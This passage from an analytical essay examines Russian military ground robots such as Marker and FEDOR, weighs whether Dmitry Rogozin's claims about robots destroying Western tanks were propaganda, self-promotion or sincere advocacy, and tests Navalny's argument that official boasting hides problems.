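- StateWatch, a think tank in Kyiv, identified 32 Russian models and found that at least 20 had been in combat, according to Defence Blog. It put Russian production at hundreds of robots a year.
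- The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. This is an American source, but the 2025 total closely matches a target that a Ukrainian defence official had announced earlier.

The percentages for particular sectors can also mislead about the war as a whole. Russia's defence minister, Andrey Belousov, said that robots and all-terrain vehicles delivered more than 12,000 tonnes of cargo in 2025. Tarasov compares this with the 8 million tonnes that Russian logistics moved for the war in 2024 and gets a share of about 0.2%. The share for ground robots must be lower, because Belousov's total includes aerial drones and all-terrain vehicles.

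Most of the ground robots are remotely operated. Mingaliev writes that operators control the Russian ones through optical fibre, radio or the mobile network, and that a robot that loses its signal can return by itself or continue along a preset route. This autonomy is useful and addresses one of the problems the Uran-9 had in Syria, but it is far from choosing targets. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that progress on the ground is slow because navigating a battlefield takes a lot of computing power. Putting the computer on the robot makes it more expensive, while computing elsewhere makes the robot depend on a vulnerable communications link again.

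Recognising targets automatically is easier for a robot than surviving near them. The German company Rheinmetall offers an armed ground robot that it says uses AI to detect and track targets. RT (2026) reported that in autumn 2026 the commander of Russia's ground forces said the army was adding AI to its reconnaissance devices to spot small drones. Rogozin's electronic catalogue was therefore not absurd, and The Debrief went too far when it suggested that most of Marker's claimed abilities were "pure fantasy" in an active combat zone. Bendett's criticism has held up better because he asked for evidence that Marker could work and survive under fire, rather than assuming the software was impossible. No such evidence was public in early 2023.

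The later growth of ground robots supports Rogozin's general argument that machines should take over some of the most dangerous jobs in a war. It also gives some support to the idea of Marker as a scout, since Russian robots now carry drones closer to the front and launch them there, according to Kretsul and Stepovoi in *Izvestia* (2026). It gives much less support to his promise about tanks, because the successful robots are small and most have a human operator.

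Rogozin now commands a Russian unit called BARS-Sarmat. In July 2026 he showed how it shoots down long-range Ukrainian drones, according to the Russian news site Bloknot (2026), though the claim comes from the unit itself. Marker's early tests included shooting down drones, but a BARS-Sarmat serviceman described a different method to TASS in July 2026. He said that when a drone comes close, a patrol crew drives out and tries to shoot it down, RT reported.

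## Whether the announcements were propaganda, self-promotion or research advocacy

Rogozin said that Marker would hit Western tanks, but there is no confirmed report that it ever fired at one. The prediction failed, but showing that he lied would require evidence that he didn't believe it when he made it.

There are three main explanations of why Rogozin made his claims, and different evidence would support each:

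- He may have been spreading propaganda, meaning that he chose his claims for their effect on an audience. Instructions from the Kremlin would be strong evidence of this, as would a private admission that the robots couldn't do what he said.
- He may have wanted to advance his career or help organisations he was close to. In that case he would tend to favour projects connected with him over better ones.
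- He may have sincerely believed in the technology. If so, he would probably have promoted it when he had little to gain, arranged tests that could embarrass him, and changed his plans when they went badly.

No instructions behind the announcements or private admissions about their purpose seem to be public, so the evidence of motive is circumstantial. The announcements could have been propaganda, self-promotion and research advocacy at once, since a politician can believe in a robot and enjoy the publicity it brings.

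### The tank claim as propaganda

The timing is the best evidence that the announcements were propaganda. Germany confirmed on 25 January 2023 that it would give Ukraine 14 Leopard 2 tanks and let other countries send theirs, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2023). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had already warned that any American tanks would "burn like all the rest", as Army Recognition reported. Rogozin made his claim about automatic tank hunting the day after Germany's announcement, in an interview with a state news agency.

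On 15 January, ten days before Germany decided to send tanks to Ukraine, Rogozin announced that Marker was going to the Donbas, and he had earlier presented it as a reconnaissance vehicle. The tank deliveries therefore don't explain why he took up Marker, though they probably explain why he started advertising it as a tank hunter.

State media had been promoting Marker for years, with glossy videos set to rock music. The Debrief lists official claims and state media reports that described Marker first as a finished test vehicle, then as a security guard, an ambulance and a defence against drones. Popular Science wrote that by January 2023 Russian promoters were touting it as a "wonder weapon", a term for a weapon expected to turn around a war that is going badly. Russia's main advances in Ukraine had stalled by then, and its army had retreated on several fronts.

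Few analysts, if any, have explicitly described Rogozin's statements about robots as signalling or information warfare. Bendett called the tank plan "PR", and Popular Science wrote that sending an untested robot into combat would be more of a "stunt" than a useful tactic. DFRLab, which tracks Russian disinformation, described forged letters about Ukrainian refugees in that week's report but didn't mention Marker. The omission is weak evidence, since the report came out only a day after the interview. *Rogozin Dmitriy Olegovich*, an entry in the Info Warfare database, lists him as a "suspect" but cites none of his statements about robots.

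Rogozin's intended audience is also uncertain, and the case that it was the Russian public rests mostly on research about other weapons. Kirilov (2025), in *Do Western Tanks "Burn Beautifully"?*, compared Russian state news agencies with the BBC and the Associated Press from January 2023 to June 2024. He found that Russian leaders and media used the quality of Russian weapons as proof that Russia could compete with the West and that its civilisation was superior. On 2 February 2023, the day Rogozin announced the Markers' arrival, Putin marked the anniversary of the victory at Stalingrad by saying that German tanks with crosses on them were threatening Russia again. A Russian robot that destroyed Leopards would have fitted this story well. But Kirilov doesn't discuss Rogozin or robots, so his study can't show that Rogozin designed the claim to fit it.

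Ukrainian soldiers are another possible audience, since Rogozin spoke of destroying the tanks "along with the crews". Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023) reported the delivery but presented Marker's abilities as Russian claims. There is no public evidence that the announcement frightened any tank crews.

The claim also reached people in the West who opposed sending the tanks. On 28 January, the American commentator Jim Rickards wrote on Twitter that Marker could destroy Abrams and Leopards from six kilometres away "like shooting fish in a barrel", and that there was no point explaining this to President Biden. SOFREP's *This Russian Robot Maker Company Is Trying to Build a Bot* reproduced his post. The post would have been useful as propaganda, but it is not evidence of Rogozin's intentions.

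Rogozin's claims differ from one that Russia's Defence Ministry made in June 2023, when it published a video that supposedly showed a strike on Leopard tanks. An analyst at DFRLab said that the vehicles appeared to be harvesters and that the first one hit was probably a crop sprayer, according to Fortune's *Russia claims tank strike video shows tractor* (2023). (Kirilov notes that the ministry later published footage that clearly showed destroyed Leopards.) The ministry's false claim was about a past event and anyone could check it against the video, whereas Rogozin was mostly predicting what Marker would do once his team had finished preparing it.

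Rogozin's statements about what Marker could already do are easier to criticise, but they are also vague. An article published by RAS-NSA argues that the loose definition of "AI" has let Russian officials apply the term to their weapons, and that outsiders struggle to verify such claims. Rogozin could likewise say truthfully that Marker drove "autonomously" while his listeners imagined a robot that fought by itself.

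### Self-promotion and the Advanced Research Foundation

Bendett has made the most detailed case that Rogozin was seeking publicity. On Twitter he said the tank plan "sounds more PR than a realistic tactic", and he told Newsweek that Rogozin was "boasting", according to Cook. He developed the argument in his Modern War Institute article, where he asked why Marker was going to Ukraine before other Russian combat robots.

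Some other Russian robots looked better suited to the job. The Shturm uses the chassis of a T-72 tank and the Udar that of an infantry fighting vehicle, so both have more protection than Marker. Yet Bendett found no news of a combat test for either. He suggested that Marker's appearance might have less to do with the Defence Ministry's needs than with "a crafty former bureaucrat with the right connections".

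Rogozin had connections to Marker. As deputy prime minister, he chaired the supervisory board of the Advanced Research Foundation, according to his biography in the Info Warfare database. He also described the designers at Android Technics as partners of the Tsar's Wolves. DW reported that Putin dismissed him from Roscosmos in July 2022. A successful Marker would have shown that he was still useful and that the Foundation had been a good idea.

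All this gives Rogozin a motive, but there is also an innocent explanation. People tend to promote projects they know, and Rogozin could get a Marker more easily than a prototype from a manufacturer he had never worked with.

Bendett said that self-promotion might explain the deployment "at least partly". He thought the choice of Marker also showed that Russia needed to display advanced technology after Ukraine had begun using AI in combat. Even a mild success would have helped show that years of spending on ground robots had produced something that worked. The defence industry would have had this motive whether or not Rogozin was involved. Bendett, quoted in The Debrief, also said that Android Technics seemed willing to lose its Markers in combat, perhaps because it was already working on other projects that could use what it learned.

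Rogozin's later behaviour suggests both a publicity motive and a practical one. *Dmitry Rogozin*, by the Ukrainian investigators at Molfar, accuses him of "political stunts" and describes his frequent trips along the front and his posts about giving awards to soldiers. It also reports that he gave anti-drone rifles and vehicles to Russian volunteer units.

### The case that he meant it

Rogozin was promoting combat robots well before he needed to rebuild his career. In March 2014 he told a Russian government newspaper that the country was developing a remote-controlled android that could drive and shoot, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Wants In on a Killer Robot Future*. He also mentioned a combat system capable of "delivering strikes on its own", without elaborating. One leading Russian analyst, who refused to be named, dismissed the story as nonsense. Rogozin turned out to be right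 about the android, since by 2017 FEDOR had driven a car and fired pistols.

Many Russian officials shared his interest. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022) describes a defence sector captivated by AI, in a country whose president had named November 2021 the month of artificial intelligence. Rogozin's enthusiasm was therefore fairly ordinary for a man in his position and can be explained without a hidden motive.

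However, the 2014 interview makes Rogozin's posts about FEDOR's shooting look worse. In it he described the android as remote-controlled, so he knew that a robot could shoot under human control. Three years later he wrote that shooting taught FEDOR to make "instant decisions" and didn't mention who was controlling it. FEDOR may have gained some decision-making software in between, but Rogozin almost certainly knew that it mattered who was in control.

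His warning about nuclear weapons is better evidence of sincerity. At the Tomsk meeting in October 2016, he said he was afraid that "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike*. He considered Russia safe from nuclear attack at the time but expected hypersonic warheads to change that. He probably reasoned that faster warheads would leave people less time to decide whether to retaliate, making it more tempting to let a computer decide.

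Someone who only wanted to sell robots would have had little reason to raise this danger. But a warning can also advertise the machines, because it implies that they will soon be good enough to be dangerous. Rogozin gave this warning in the same week he said androids would pilot Russia's next spacecraft.

The tests that followed his announcements are also evidence that he was serious. Roscosmos flew FEDOR, and when its legs proved useless in orbit, Rogozin said publicly that the next robot wouldn't have any. Markers reached the Donbas, as Army Recognition's *Four Russian Marker combat UGVs arrive in Donbas for operational testing* reported. If he had wanted only a headline, he could have stopped after the interview. Still, the delivery could also have served as publicity, since robots being unloaded from a truck make good video and a delivery is much easier to arrange than a fight with a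 tank.

The people building the robots also had mixed motives, combining national prestige with a research goal. A week before FEDOR's launch, Yevgeny Dudorov of Android Technics told Russian media that the flight was Russia's response to foreign powers in the space technology race, according to VOA's *Russian Robot FEDOR Tweeted from Space a Plagiarized Picture of Earth* (2019). He said that the American Robonaut 2 had failed and that FEDOR was an attempt to restore faith in using robots in space.

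Sincere belief explains why Rogozin kept returning to robots between 2014 and 2023. A desire for publicity, for himself or for Russia, better explains why he left out the operator in 2017 and why he presented a test vehicle as a tank hunter the day after the tank decisions.

### Navalny's argument about boasting

After watching a video of a robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny (2016) argued that boasting can do harm even when the speaker is sincere. His post attacks the Russian state's military robotics in general and does not name Rogozin.

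Navalny dismissed lack of money as an excuse. He put DARPA's annual budget at about $3 billion, and claimed that Russian officials had stolen $15 billion from the Olympics alone. He blamed "endless lies and empty bravado" instead. He argued that once officials have loudly announced a success, they can't speak as loudly about its problems, so they hush the problems up, nobody fixes them, and they get worse. In his view, without a free press or a parliament that checks the government, nobody else exposes the problems either. He concluded that Russia would never have "cool robots" without democracy.

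The conclusion is too strong. The Soviet Union had at least two battalions of remote-controlled "tele-tanks" in 1941, according to The Moscow Times, although they didn't last long against the German invasion. China, which is not a democracy either, builds many of the world's humanoid robots today.

The narrower claim about hushing up problems is more plausible, but the Uran-9 is a counterexample. Bendett writes that after the trial in Syria there was a "very public admission" that such robots were not ready for direct combat. The Defence Ministry said it had made changes, and then bought some of the vehicles. This is roughly what Navalny thought the system couldn't do. After the purchase, however, the ministry disclosed very little about further tests.

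At first glance, FEDOR's Twitter account appears to have tried to hide problems more crudely, by insulting critics. In October 2020, it accused the retired cosmonauts Maxim Surayev and Alexander Samokutyayev, both by then members of parliament, of drunkenness. One post added, "My opinion of people is low." According to The Moscow Times, Surayev had been mocking the space programme with pictures comparing the cramped Soyuz with the comfortable seats of SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

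If Roscosmos was running the account, a state agency was abusing people for pointing out its failings. But nobody has established who ran it. These are the main clues:

- VOA reports that the first post, in July 2019, included a video from inside the Soyuz capsule, a month before launch. This suggests that the operator had help from someone on the project, though not necessarily at Roscosmos.
- Ars Technica suspected Rogozin, partly because the insults resembled his own style on Twitter, according to Futurism (2020). He no longer had a personal account there.
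- Rogozin denied that he or any state employee was involved, as Cuthbertson (2020), in *Russian space robot removed from Twitter after accusing human cosmonauts*, reported. He told journalists to write to Fedor instead.
- The Brussels Times' *Russian robot-cosmonaut goes rogue, insults officials on Twitter* calls the account "state-run" but offers no evidence. The same article says that FEDOR went on a brief spacewalk, which it didn't.

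The Brussels Times also reports that an unknown person later took over the account and turned it against Rogozin. This person alleged that Rogozin used to post from it while drunk, and that he had insisted on giving FEDOR legs to "show the Americans" that Russia had combat robots. The claim about the legs would be important evidence of signalling if true, but it comes from an anonymous enemy of Rogozin and nobody seems to have confirmed it. There isn't enough evidence to attribute the insults to Roscosmos or Rogozin.

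Russian robots have continued to embarrass their promoters without any known involvement by Rogozin. In November 2025, developers in Moscow unveiled AIdol, which they presented as the country's first humanoid robot with AI. It walked unsteadily onstage to the theme from *Rocky*, tried to wave, and fell over. Vladimir Vitukhin, the founder of the company behind it, blamed the dark hall, saying the robot's cameras were sensitive to lighting, according to Meduza's *Russia's AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance*.

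The head of a Russian technology association had warned that the developers had put little work into AIdol's walking. This fits Navalny's complaint that Russians show off machines before they are ready. But the weakness was already known, and the company discussed the fall with journalists the same day.

The robots shown at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in June 2026 also drew criticism. They danced and played football, but a reporter from the Russian outlet RBC couldn't get one of them to say its name, according to Nasha Niva's *Russian robots were shown at the economic forum in St. Petersburg* (2026). Ilya Tumanov, a pro-war blogger known as Fighterbomber, wrote that if these were the achievements, it was scary to imagine what the media weren't showing.

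Navalny, on the opposite side of Russian politics, had made much the same complaint ten years earlier. Tumanov's mockery supports Navalny's view that Russian promoters present weak robots as triumphs, but it also shows that the boasting doesn't silence everyone. Navalny's argument depends more on whether engineers can tell their superiors that a robot doesn't work, and a blogger's jokes are poor evidence about that.
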